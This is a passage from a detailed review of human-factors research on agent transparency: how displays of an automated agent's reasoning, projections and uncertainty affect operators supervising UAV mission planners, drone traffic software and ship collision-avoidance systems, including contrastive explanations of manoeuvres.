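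The first display showed only the agent's proposals (SAT level 1). The second added the agent's reasoning, and the third added the expected outcome and its uncertainty. Suppose the commander has just ordered the team to stay out of sight, and the agent recommends a boat. With the first display, the participant has to guess whether the agent took the order into account. If the second display gives speed as the reason for choosing the boat, the participant can see that the agent didn't take the order into account.

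Participants accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones with either fuller display than with the first, and they did best at both with the fullest. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not rise. Mercado and colleagues contrast this with earlier research, in which transparency improved performance but slowed people down and increased their workload.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar base-defense task to separate projections from uncertainty, which the earlier study's third display had combined. They dropped the first display and added uncertainty only in the last one. The agent was again wrong three times in eight.

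| | First experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Displays compared | Level 1; levels 1–2; levels 1–3 with uncertainty | Levels 1–2; levels 1–3; levels 1–3 with uncertainty |
| Correct acceptances and rejections | Highest with the fullest display | Highest with the fullest display |
| Response time | No significant difference | Longest with the fullest display |
| Workload | No significant difference | No significant difference |
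| Trust in the agent's decisions | Highest with the fullest display | Highest without uncertainty |
| Perceived usability | Highest with the fullest display | Highest without uncertainty, lowest with it |

The follow-up confirmed that a fuller display can improve decisions, but it provides weaker evidence about the effect of showing uncertainty than it was designed to. The significant gain in accuracy was between the sparsest and fullest displays, which differ in both projections and uncertainty. The changed layout may also have partly caused the slower responses.

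The more useful finding for a designer is that people made their best decisions with the display they rated least usable. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which combined a focus group, brief exposures to the screen and an experiment, found the same pattern. A company that chose a display by operators' preference might therefore reject the one that best supports their decisions. The dip in trust is not necessarily a fault, because people should have some doubts about an agent that is wrong three times in eight.

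### Checking the agent's sums

In those experiments, the agent was wrong because it lacked information. Researchers at the University of Western Australia built a version of the task in which the agent could also miscalculate. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested it with 193 students and members of the public. In each of 120 missions, participants had up to 60 seconds to choose between two vehicles.

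In an invented example of the task, an aircraft would reach the search area in 20 minutes and a boat in 28. The aircraft is harder to detect but uses more fuel. Speed and stealth count for 45 per cent each and fuel for 10, so the aircraft scores 90 to the boat's 10. But a thunderstorm on the aircraft's route adds 12 minutes, bringing its time to 32. The boat is now better on both speed and fuel, which makes it the right choice by 55 to 45. If the agent leaves out the storm, it recommends the aircraft.

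Both displays had a map with the two routes, each vehicle's figures and a yellow symbol for every hazard. A hazard counted only if its symbol lay on a route. A table beside the map marked each vehicle as "Better" or "Poorer" on each quality, with taller rows for more important qualities. Bars showed the agent's final scores. When the agent had taken a hazard into account, the fuller display also showed that hazard's symbol above the bar, with the original score and the amount added or subtracted.

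In the example, the simpler display would show a 20-minute bar for the aircraft. The participant would have to find the storm on the map and do the addition to discover the error. On the fuller display, the participant could notice the error from the missing storm symbol above the bar.

Some errors left the recommendation correct. For example, if the agent added 10 minutes for the storm instead of 12, the aircraft would still arrive after the boat. Participants therefore had to judge both the plan and the accuracy of the information behind it. Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as correct only if both judgements were right, which makes it harder to score well by agreeing with everything.

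| Average per participant | Simpler display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted, with information judged correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 64.8 |

All four differences were statistically significant. People decided faster even though they had more on the screen. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the symbols and bars, since many other studies had presented the agent's reasoning as text. The fuller display also reduced the participants' work, because those checking the agent could compare its sums with the map instead of doing the sums themselves.

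### A bad reputation and a good one

The same experiment varied how reliable the agent was. It gave accurate information and the right plan in 65 per cent of missions for about half the participants, and in 90 per cent for the others. With the simpler display, people did worse on good plans when the agent was less reliable. With the fuller display, the agent's reliability made no significant difference. People could judge each plan by the reasoning shown, and the agent's past errors did less to discourage them from taking its good advice.

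The fuller display was less useful against bad plans. People who used it rejected 76 per cent of bad plans from the less reliable agent but only 65 per cent from the more reliable one. People with the simpler display rejected 67 per cent of the more reliable agent's bad plans, so about a third of these plans were accepted with either display. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the fuller display less closely once they trusted the agent. They did not track where participants looked, so they cannot rule out that people looked at the information but failed to understand it.

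The drop from 76 to 65 per cent is also less certain than the gain on good plans. It appeared in a planned comparison, but there was no significant effect of reliability, the display or the two combined in the overall test. The more reliable agent made errors in at most 12 of the 120 missions, and some of those errors were harmless, so each person's rejection rate depends on only a few decisions.

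A more reliable agent can still be safer even if people miss a larger share of its errors, because it makes fewer of them. If one agent recommends 35 bad plans in 100 missions and another recommends 10, then at the rejection rates for the fuller display, people would accept about eight of the first agent's bad plans and between three and four of the second's.

### Agreeing more without catching more

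Several of the Australian experiments have this weakness. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reviews two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and her colleagues. In both, more transparency made people better at telling good plans from bad but also more inclined to agree with the automation. Most of the improvement came from accepting more good plans rather than rejecting more bad ones.

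Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing such choices, measures the two effects separately. Let H be the proportion of good plans that a person accepts and F the proportion of bad plans that the person accepts. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Bias, the general tendency to accept or reject, is

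c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

and a negative value means that the person leans towards accepting. Suppose a new display raises H from 0.80 to 0.90 while F stays at 0.35. Sensitivity rises from 1.23 to 1.67, which looks like much better judgement, and bias moves from −0.23 to −0.45. Yet the operator still accepts 35 per cent of the bad plans, exactly as before. For a supervisor whose job is to stop bad plans, the rejection rate matters more than either of these measures.

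In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made participants agree with the agent more often, reject fewer bad plans and become worse at telling good plans from bad ones, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. This contradicts Mercado and colleagues, whose participants rejected more bad plans as the display showed more information.

Zou and Borst cite the same 2021 experiment among those in which transparency helped. They also take it to suggest that a projected outcome may be just another type of information, rather than a higher level of transparency as in the SAT model. Both readings can be right if reasons helped and projections did not. People can check a reason, whereas they may simply be reassured by a prediction that the plan will succeed.

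### Does it help to show the agent's confidence?

An agent could also warn people when it is more likely to be wrong. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with an agent that was right 75 per cent of the time. Every student used both a simpler and a fuller display. For about half the students, the agent also labelled each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

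The fuller display again made people more accurate and faster, lowered their workload and raised their trust. The confidence label had no overall effect on any of these. But when it showed that the agent was only somewhat confident, people took longer and rejected more of both the bad plans and the good ones, so the label changed how willing they were to agree without improving their judgment of the plans.

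The paper describes an earlier study of advice about ice on aircraft, in which pilots had done something similar. Many said that they disagreed with any low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right. The wording of a warning may matter too. Devlin, Brown and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The effectiveness of uncertainty communication with varied automation reliability*, a study of UAV supervision, that specific information about uncertainty is necessary but potentially not enough. A message that the agent has no current wind data over the ridge would direct the operator to something on the screen, which "somewhat confident" does not do.

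Participants in the confidence experiment had at most 25 seconds per mission, compared with 60 in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, and transparency still helped. But the time pressure was not severe, because people in the earlier experiment took 13 to 18 seconds on average to decide correctly. Everyone also had the same limit, so the experiment cannot show how the value of a display changes when operators have less time.

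Transparent displays help operators moderately. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, from the same university, reports that fuller displays improved accuracy by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.43) in the group's earlier experiments. By the usual convention, this is a small to medium effect.

### Information without a recommendation

If a recommendation makes people less critical, a designer might leave it out and give them only the information. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this idea with 142 students, who each chose vehicles for 120 missions, half of them with a recommendation from an automated agent. One group had no extra information, a second saw the agent's final scores, and a third also saw the workings behind them. The agent recommended the right vehicle in 82.5 per cent of missions.

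Students were slightly better at noticing whether the information was accurate without a recommendation (94 per cent) than with one (93 per cent). This fits the idea that people examine information more closely when they have to decide for themselves. But they chose the right vehicle in only 85 per cent of missions without a recommendation, compared with 89 per cent with one.

The extra information raised accuracy only when the students also had a recommendation. Students with both chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, better than the agent alone and better than the 86 per cent for students who had the information but no recommendation. However, the overall test did not find that the value of the information depended on having a recommendation, so this pattern needs to be replicated. At least in this task, the results do not support removing the recommendation.

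Decision times are a reason not to show final scores without their workings. Students needed 14.2 seconds for a correct decision without extra information, 19.9 seconds with the scores alone, and 15.7 seconds with the workings as well. A score alone gives people something to verify but no quick way to verify it. In the fan-out formula, this longer interaction time would reduce the number of vehicles one person could handle.

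### More than one agent

In the experiments so far, each participant supervised one agent, even when that agent planned for six vehicles. Other operators supervise several agents that each report separately. *The effect of autonomy transparency in human-robot interactions*, a preliminary study of people managing several different UAVs, argues that without suitable feedback from the robots, the operator's cognitive limits will restrict what such teams can do.

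In an experiment published in 2015, UAVs of different types sent their operator text messages about their autonomous capabilities. Providing more of this information reduced operators' workload and improved their situation awareness and performance. Operators also rated the aircraft as more competent, predictable and reliable. Text can therefore work, although Gegoff and colleagues' experience with symbols suggests that it may not be the fastest format. Messages also accumulate, so a format that works for a few aircraft could overwhelm an operator supervising twenty.

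In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) used an uncrewed-vehicle assistant and a ship system in the same experiments. The assistant, adapted from Bhaskara and colleagues' 2021 experiment, scored vehicles on travel time, search time and fuel use, and recommended two. Its calculations were correct, but participants received late information that could change which vehicle was best.

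The ship system kept a vessel on a planned path. Participants watched four readings and followed fixed rules to choose one of five responses, from "OK" to "Full takeover". For example, the right response was a full takeover if two or more readings had crossed their limits.

In the first experiment, 12 students worked with either one agent at a time or two at once. The total number of tasks was the same, so any difference came from dividing their attention. With two agents, average workload rose from about 40 to 48 out of 100, self-rated situation awareness fell from 25 to 17, and participants reported being further out of the loop. Awareness fell further when the two agents were of different types. An operator responsible for both ships and drones at a remote operations centre would face this further loss of awareness.

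The second experiment, with 22 other students, compared a basic display with one that added the agent's reasoning:

| Average | Basic display | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 75% | 82% |
| Workload | 42 | 36 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 17 | 23 |
| Self-rated out-of-the-loop problem | 14 | 12 |

All four differences were significant, but the gain in accuracy was only about one more correct response in the 16 tasks of each condition. Participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed while missing something important. For the ship system, the basic display flagged abnormal readings, and the fuller one analysed them further. Since the right response depended on how many readings were abnormal and in what way, the fuller display probably did part of the participants' task for them.

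Xu and colleagues did not test whether transparency makes up for the burden of a second agent. Their first experiment varied the number of agents and their second varied transparency, but neither varied both.

### What controllers want from drone traffic software

Unlike a mission planner, a drone traffic supervisor has to keep many companies' drones away from one another and from crewed aircraft. Zou and Borst, at Delft University of Technology, asked 12 licensed air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts what they would want to see when software reroutes drones near an airport. They offered 20 items of information and drew prototypes to display them on a map.

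Some items described the traffic and the plan, such as a drone's new route and how close it would come to a crewed aircraft. Zou and Borst call this "operational transparency". Others showed how the route-finding algorithm worked, for example by colouring every cell it had checked or animating its search, which they call "engineering transparency". A third kind, such as the area a drone could reach on its remaining charge, explained both the plan and the limits of the search.

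Participants rated the items for three situations. In the first, one medical drone had to cross near a runway while a crewed aircraft was landing. In the second, the software could not find a route, and in the third, several drones needed to cross at once.

Both groups found operational information significantly more useful than engineering information. One controller wanted to know why the software had chosen a route and what the route's disadvantages were, but not how the software had found it. Ratings for the algorithm's workings were higher when the software failed and lower when traffic was heavy. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the workings off the main screen but easy to open. More than a quarter of the controllers never wanted to see them.

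Drone experts and air traffic controllers disagreed about the value of seeing the probability that two aircraft would come too close. The drone experts liked having it because a high probability could help them decide when to intervene. One controller objected that "ATC does not control considering probability", and another would increase the separation whatever the probability was. Controllers preferred to see where the aircraft would come closest and how far apart they would be, because they can compare a distance directly with the separation rules without having to decide how much risk is too much.

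Controllers of crewed aircraft have expressed similar preferences. Zou and Borst describe a European project, ARTIMATION, in which controllers chose the display that showed only the proposed solution because they were short of time. The controllers thought the explanations would be useful in training and wanted them hidden but available during real operations.

These are opinions about drawings, not results from supervising traffic, and the follow-up by Stowers and colleagues showed that such preferences can mislead. Some ratings also changed once people had seen the prototypes, with controllers finding the information more useful in heavy traffic than they had from the written descriptions, and drone experts finding it less useful.

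### From two choices to a working fleet

The experiments that measured decisions relied heavily on students, most of them around 20 years old in the Australian studies. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 study, participants learned the job from two 20-minute presentations and 20 practice missions. The researchers acknowledge that experts differ from novices in skill and motivation. An experienced operator might spot a missing storm with either display, which would make the fuller display less valuable, or might use the time the fuller display saves to check for other problems. Only the Delft study involved professionals, and it did not measure their performance.

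The tasks were also simpler than supervising a fleet. In the Australian version, participants could not amend a plan or ask for a third one. No other vehicle drifted off course while they decided. Bainbridge's objection is that people cannot judge a computer's answer unless they can work it out themselves. It hardly applied here, because the screen contained everything needed to find the right answer by hand.

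The map in those experiments was also always accurate, so when the agent miscalculated, participants could compare its figures with the correct ones. In the river search, the agent used an outdated wind forecast, and a display based on the same forecast would make the faulty plan look sound. Mercado and colleagues tested a situation closer to this one, because their participants received information from the commander that the agent lacked. A fleet operator needs a similar outside source, or at least a display that shows the forecast's age.

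The biggest difference is how often the agents failed. They were wrong in between a tenth and three-eighths of missions, and few companies would put an agent that unreliable in charge of real aircraft. The Australian participants also found out after every mission whether the advice had been good. An operator who sees a bad plan every few minutes, and learns immediately that it was bad, has good reason to keep checking.

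Researchers use unreliable agents so that participants see enough bad recommendations to analyse. If an agent made one bad recommendation in 1,000, a participant with 120 missions would have about an 11 per cent chance of seeing one. All 193 participants in Gegoff and colleagues' 2023 experiment would have seen about 23 between them, too few to compare four groups. But those participants struggled most to reject bad plans from the more reliable agent, and even that agent was far less reliable than a fleet would need.

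A company could test its operators in its own simulator by planting a few known bad plans among weeks of good ones and recording how many of the bad plans they approve. This would take much longer than a two-and-a-half-hour session with students, but it would measure how well supervisors do the job that the safety case depends on.

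## How can a display show a ship's collision-avoidance decisions?

The radar screen on a ship's bridge is already crowded with other vessels, buoys and the coastline, and the navigator also watches an electronic chart that shows the route and the depths. A display for supervising a CAS has to add the system's plan, and some of the reasons for it, without making the traffic hard to see.

Two researchers in Norway have taken different approaches to this question. Koen van de Merwe, of the classification society DNV, started with what the software does at each stage of avoiding a collision and asked which parts a supervisor should see. Andreas Nygard Madsen, a trained deck officer who teaches at NTNU, started with what a navigator has to be aware of. Van de Merwe is a co-author of Madsen's main paper, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

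### From the bridge to a list of requirements

Van de Merwe's team began by studying how navigators avoid collisions without a CAS. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators in their working environment, according to *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the doctoral thesis that collects the team's articles. According to *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (van de Merwe, 2023), they also drew on the COLREGs, written procedures and case studies, and checked their analysis with experts in workshops.

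They used goal-directed task analysis, in which the analyst takes a goal, lists the decisions a person must make to reach it, and then lists the information needed for each decision. In the crossing with the tanker, the goal is to pass at a safe distance. Without a CAS, the navigator needs the tanker's position, course, speed and CPA to decide whether there is a risk of collision. A supervisor needs the same information, but also has to decide whether the software has recognised the risk. That requires the software's own estimate of the CPA and the role it has assigned to each ship.

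The list is long, and the analysis does not establish how much of it a display should show, or when. Navigators can describe how they judge an encounter, but few have supervised a CAS, so the researchers had to infer some of the requirements by reasoning about a job that hardly exists yet.

To put the list in order, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023), in *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, sorted it with the four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which they adapted to collision avoidance:

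| Original stage | Stage in collision avoidance | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Condition detection | Detected objects |
| Analysing information | Condition analysis | A picture of the risks |
| Deciding | Action planning | Planned actions |
| Acting | Action control | The manoeuvre itself |

The right-hand column lists the product that each stage of the model passes to the next. These products make the model useful for a display because a designer can draw them on the screen.

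### Three layers on the radar screen

Van de Merwe and colleagues turned the stages into layers that build on one another. They put the decision first, reasoning that a supervisor first wants to know whether the software can avoid the collision. The analysis behind the decision comes next, and the raw detections come last. Acting has no layer because the software is only carrying out what it has already decided.

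| Layer | On the radar screen | In the tables beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Own ship's planned track in three six-minute steps; "GW" if it intends to give way | Current and next actions, including speed |
| Analysis | The ship with the highest collision risk in red; another ship that matters to the manoeuvre in orange; codes for the type of encounter and vessel; an indicator of where own ship can manoeuvre in the next six minutes | More data on these ships; the factors the software considered in setting a safe speed |
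| Acquisition | A green circle around every target the software has detected, with an initial classification | The status of the sensors |

In the crossing, the cargo ship must give way to a tanker but waits five minutes because a fishing boat is in the way. With the decision layer alone, the navigator would see the ship's track run straight on and then bend to starboard behind the tanker. The letters "GW" would show that the software has identified the cargo ship as the one that must give way, but the display would not explain the wait. The analysis layer would colour the tanker red and the fishing boat orange, and the indicator around the ship would show that it could not yet turn to starboard. The navigator could work out from these marks why the ship was waiting, without needing a written explanation.

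A navigator can find vessels the software has missed by comparing the acquisition layer's marks with the camera picture. The other two layers do not allow this, because a ship with no colour could be one the software has judged harmless or one it has not detected.

Van de Merwe and colleagues' order of priority is sensible for a supervisor who has to approve a manoeuvre quickly. But the marks needed to spot a missed vessel are added last, and a designer who wants a cleaner screen would remove them first. A layer does not have to be added or removed as a whole, though. Green circles take up little room, so a designer could keep them on the screen at all times and leave the sensor tables for later.

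### Seventy encounters

The researchers needed enough encounters to test the layers without participants starting to recognise them. A navigator with five years' experience and a naval certificate created 70 in a desktop simulator. Of these, 22 were based on head-on meetings, 24 on crossings and 24 on overtaking. Twelve of the 70 had no collision risk, which matters because a supervisor must also recognise when the software should do nothing. Others put own ship in the stand-on role, placed land nearby or included a target that could not manoeuvre freely, for example because it was taking on fuel.

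Half of the encounters had low complexity, meaning that own ship could turn in any direction. In the other half, which had high complexity, a buoy or another vessel blocked some of its options. The number of ships on the screen was a separate criterion, so an encounter with many ships could still have low complexity.

Two licensed navigators spent a day and a half checking the encounters. They judged whether there was a risk of collision, what type it was and which ship had to act, and rated how realistic each encounter was. In another workshop, two navigators with 5 and 19 years' experience thought aloud while looking at five encounters with the layers added. The researchers asked how they believed the software would solve the conflict, not how they would solve it themselves. This was a useful distinction because an experienced navigator can often predict a sensible manoeuvre without looking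 at the display. The team revised both the encounters and the layers after these sessions. Two people are too few to show that most navigators would understand a symbol, though they are enough to find a confusing one.

### The experiment with 34 navigators

The team then ran a controlled experiment with 34 navigators, published in 2024, on the influence of transparency and complexity. Van de Merwe and colleagues had planned for each participant to play the supervisor of a CAS and judge how understandable the traffic situations were with different levels and types of transparency. The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload, and concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

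The workload result went against the team's reason for using layers, which was that showing all the information at once would probably overload the supervisor. The result does fit the pattern that van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments.

However, a modest rise in workload could easily have gone undetected, so the lack of an effect is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if every navigator had used every display, a standard test on 34 people would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.3 standard deviations. A modest rise may matter to someone watching three ships through an eight-hour shift.

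The term "task performance" also needs to be used carefully, because accuracy and speed can change in opposite directions, as they did with the fullest display in Stowers and colleagues' experiment.

### Starting from the navigator

Madsen followed the international standard for human-centred design. Designers who use it study a product's intended users and the setting they work in, specify what those users need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs. They repeat these steps until the design meets the needs.

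Navigation in this setting turned out to depend on more than the COLREGs. Madsen's *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* includes examples of a vessel that gives way to a ship on its port side and one that speeds up to pass ahead of a ship to starboard. In an ordinary crossing, the first vessel should keep its course and speed, and the second should avoid crossing ahead if it can. A supervisor who saw a collision-avoidance system make either manoeuvre would reasonably suspect a fault. To tell a fault from a sound response to local conditions, the supervisor would need to see the software's prediction of what would happen next.

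*Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* tested an early mock-up that showed only the decision. Navigators used it in a full-mission simulator, which reproduces a ship's bridge. The electronic chart displayed a suggested route with waypoints, either to avoid a collision or to keep the present course and speed, and marked approaching ships with the AIS symbols that navigators know. After the scenarios, the navigators said how trustworthy and interpretable they found the system and suggested improvements.

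A route on a chart, like van de Merwe's decision layer, shows the navigator where the ship will go but leaves them to guess which vessels the software took into account. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) went beyond the single route in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*. They built several layers from labels, diagrams and simulations, and organised them by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

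Nautical students and licensed navigators tried the layers in a simulator. The researchers measured their awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulation at unannounced moments, hides the screens and asks, for example, where a certain ship is, whether it has to give way, or where it will be in a few minutes. The researchers then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. This method is more reliable than the self-ratings that Xu and colleagues used.

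Participants preferred the layers that supported projection, the third level of awareness. In a summary, Madsen reports that the layers improved performance and level 3 awareness, and identifies the system's projection as the most important thing to show. But the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and participants tended towards passive decision-making.

If the screen displays the software's forecast of where a ship will be, the gain in projection may come from participants remembering that forecast when asked about the future. This is useful as long as the forecast is right. A navigator who knows the forecast for a tanker but has not checked its present course will repeat any error in the forecast.

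A navigator's decision not to intervene is hard to judge, because leaving the software alone is often correct, for example when own ship has to stand on. Madsen lists refraining from intervention when necessary among the lessons of his work. A navigator who understands the plan and lets it run behaves the same way as one who has stopped thinking about it, and only encounters where the software is wrong reveal the difference.

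### Which parts to show, and when

Van de Merwe's layers divide the information by the software's stages, while Madsen's divide the same information by the navigator's level of awareness. The expected distance to the tanker is a product of analysis in van de Merwe's scheme and a projection in Madsen's. The planned turn is a decision in van de Merwe's scheme, but it falls under Madsen's level 3 because it shows the navigator where the ship will be.

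Both papers nevertheless support showing the ship's next moves first when a display has room for very little. Van de Merwe and colleagues put the planned track in the minimum display because they reasoned that supervisors would want it first, and Madsen's participants preferred the forward-looking layers.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, combined the two lines of work in an interface that takes its inspiration from van de Merwe's layers. It also includes contrastive explanations, short statements of why the software preferred its manoeuvre to another. On the other points, the designs compare as follows:

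| | Van de Merwe and colleagues | Jose and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Always visible | The decision layer, as the minimum | Proposed, alternative and original tracks; courses and speeds; data on other ships; explanations |
| On request | Left open | Left for future work |
| Own ship's future positions | A track in three six-minute steps | Dots along the track, further apart at higher speed |
| Other ships' future positions | Not a separate item in the layers | Dots in each ship's colour |
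| Objects the software is unsure about | No special mark | None in the test, since the software knew every ship's position |

How a display draws future positions can affect whether a navigator sees a danger. Suppose it draws the present courses of the cargo ship and the tanker as plain lines, and the ships are due to collide where the lines cross. If the tanker were making 6 knots instead of 12, the lines would look the same, but the ships would pass about 1.8 nautical miles apart. To distinguish the two cases, a navigator has to know when each ship will reach each point on its line.

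Both designs deal with this by marking time along the track. Van de Merwe and colleagues make each step cover the same amount of time as the radar's vectors, the lines that show how far a vessel will travel in a set time. If the step and the tanker's vector both cover six minutes, the navigator can compare the tip of the vector with the end of the cargo ship's first step to see where both ships will be in six minutes. For later steps, the navigator has to extend the tanker's line by eye. If the display shows dots for every ship at the same time intervals, the navigator doesn't have to do this.

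Neither design helps much when the system is unsure what an object is. In van de Merwe's acquisition layer, a radar echo that might be a fishing boat or a buoy would get a green circle and an initial classification like any other target, so the navigator couldn't tell that the label was a guess. A dashed circle, or a small camera image beside the label, would at least show the navigator which targets to check. The sensor status in the tables is only a partial substitute, because a fully working radar can still return an ambiguous echo.

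Participants in Jose and colleagues' study disagreed about when explanations should appear, and one ignored them in a simple encounter because the track was enough. Showing details only on request suits a navigator with a specific question, such as how far the ship will pass from the tanker. It works poorly for missed objects, because a navigator who does not suspect that anything is missing has no reason to open the layer that would reveal it.

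### Short encounters with a well-behaved system

Most of these tests were easier for the software than a real voyage. In van de Merwe and colleagues' 70 encounters, own ship was never in direct conflict with more than one vessel and never had to give way to one ship while standing on for another. The encounters also included no bad weather, technical failure or risk of grounding. The researchers set these limits to keep the encounters comparable, which makes a difference between two displays easier to interpret, but the limits also exclude many of the situations in which a collision-avoidance system is most likely to fail.

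In Jose and colleagues' study, four experienced deck officers each watched videos of four encounters. Two of the encounters involved several vessels, and in one of these the ship had to give way to one vessel and stand on for another. The officers could accept the software's proposed manoeuvre or decline it and take over. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals.

Three of the four rejections came in the same encounter, with two ships approaching head-on. The officers wanted to talk to the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break one of the COLREGs. They wanted to know what the other crews would accept, which more detail about the software's plan would not have shown. Van de Merwe also says in his slides, following Endsley, that transparency has limited effect if the supervisor has no means of control. A supervisor who can only accept the software's plan or take over has very little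 control short of steering the ship.

The officers could pause and rewind the videos, so we cannot tell from the study how quickly they would have decided on watch. The other ships always sailed straight on, so the predicted dots were never wrong. Own ship was an agile 8-metre boat, which can wait much longer before avoiding a collision than a loaded cargo ship can.

Larger groups have tested less realistic displays. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 66 people with links to the Antwerp Maritime Academy, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Each participant looked at still chart images of two scenarios, first without and then with advice from a "maritime assistant". The advice was scripted and always correct.

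Respondents mostly disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do, which is unsurprising because their own judgements were already correct. Their trust was practically the same after the dense and simple scenarios, but this shows little about whether they would rely on the assistant appropriately, since it gave them no reason to trust it less. In their comments, they worried about faulty sensors, GPS spoofing (false position signals) and junior officers who would stop thinking for themselves. The survey included no faulty sensor data or bad advice, so it could not test whether respondents would notice either.

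*Transparent systems, opaque results* has the opposite strengths. Its second experiment used an aid that often erred. Participants had to turn to avoid a collision in 32 of 40 encounters, and the aid recommended the correct turn in only 24 of those 32. But the participants were 56 psychology students at their own computers, and the transparent version added a confidence rating to the recommendation, not layers on a radar screen. Unlike a licensed navigator, who can work out the correct turn independently, a student who cannot read an encounter has little basis for questioning the aid's advice.

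Jose and colleagues call for trials in high-fidelity simulators or ROCs. A proper test of the layers would need licensed navigators, a watch long enough for attention to drift, and a few different planted errors. The software might miss a yacht, misread a ship's course, or choose a turn that is legal but too small for the other crew to notice. If navigators noticed the bad turn but not the missed yacht, the decision layer would be working but the acquisition layer would not.

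## How can the system explain why it chose a manoeuvre?

A layered radar display can show that the ship will turn to starboard and which vessels the software took into account, but it does not show why the software chose to turn rather than slow down. A navigator who would have slowed down needs to know whether there was a good reason for the turn or the software made a mistake.

The system can give a contrastive explanation, which compares the manoeuvre it chose with one alternative at a time. Jose and colleagues use this approach to shorten explanations, drawing on social-science research which found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A complete explanation would be far too long to read on watch, because it would cover every manoeuvre the system considered and everything it calculated about each.

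### From costs to a sentence

The planner in their study tests a set of changes to the ship's course and speed. It simulates the track each change would produce, predicts where the other vessels will go, and adds up seven penalties for each track. One is for the risk of collision, two relate to the COLREGs, two measure how far the track departs from the autopilot's course and speed, and two measure how much it changes the previous command. The planner picks the track with the lowest total, follows it for five seconds and then recalculates.

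The explanation software compares the chosen track with the original route and with one alternative. The alternative is the best-scoring track of a certain kind, such as a turn to port or a reduction in speed. Supervisors could choose the kind, but in the study the researchers chose it for each encounter.

For each comparison, the software finds the cost on which the chosen track gains most. Here is an invented example with three costs:

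| Cost | Chosen turn | Alternative | Gain from the chosen turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Deviation from the route | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Total | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The largest gain is 7, on collision risk. That number would mean nothing to a navigator, so the software replaces it with a measure it recorded while calculating the cost. The measure is the CPA for collision risk, the rule number for the COLREGs, and the change in course or speed for deviation. A template then turns the measure into a short explanation, for example that the chosen turn passes the tanker at 1.5 nautical miles and the alternative at 0.4.

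The text leaves out the broken rule because Jose and colleagues report only one cost per comparison, to avoid overloading the navigator. It leaves out the deviation because the method considers only costs that are lower for the chosen track, so it never shows where the alternative is better.

The omission is harmless in this example because the chosen turn's total of 6 is much lower than the alternative's 15. Suppose instead that the alternative's penalties are 5 for collision risk, 0 for the COLREGs and 1.5 for deviation, a total of 6.5. The chosen turn's total is then only 0.5 lower, and the planner would have selected the alternative if the designers had given deviation just over 20 per cent more weight. The display would still report only the better CPA. A navigator who knew how close the choice was might prefer the alternative for a reason the planner does not account for, such as a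 pilot boat waiting on the original route.

The method can also always find something favourable to report. The chosen track has the lowest total, so any track with a higher total must be worse on at least one factor. A planner with badly set weights would therefore produce explanations as persuasive as those of a good one. Designers could reduce this problem by adding a line that states the chosen track's largest disadvantage, such as two extra miles of sailing.

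Another remedy is to rank the planner's aims instead of adding up penalties. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) applies such a ranking to the COLREGs in good visibility, and puts avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the rules for encounters. In a strict ranking, no lower aim can outweigh a higher one, so the reason for choosing one track over another is the highest aim on which they differ. The drawback is that the ship would make a long detour for a tiny gain in safety unless the designers set the planner to ignore small differences.

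### Questions the comparison misses

In the crossing with the tanker, the navigator wants to know why the ship is waiting five minutes before turning. Jose and colleagues' alternatives differ from the chosen track in direction, speed or distance from the original route, but not in timing. The software also creates its explanation for the first moment when the planner will leave the autopilot's course, so it would explain the turn but not the wait. A different trigger could help by having the software compare the present course with an immediate turn to starboard.

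To give the navigator time to read the explanation, the software simulates the encounter in advance, in five-second steps, until it reaches that first departure. The explanation is therefore a forecast, and if the tanker slows down in the meantime, the planner may choose a different track for a different reason. The display will then have to replace an explanation the navigator has just read.

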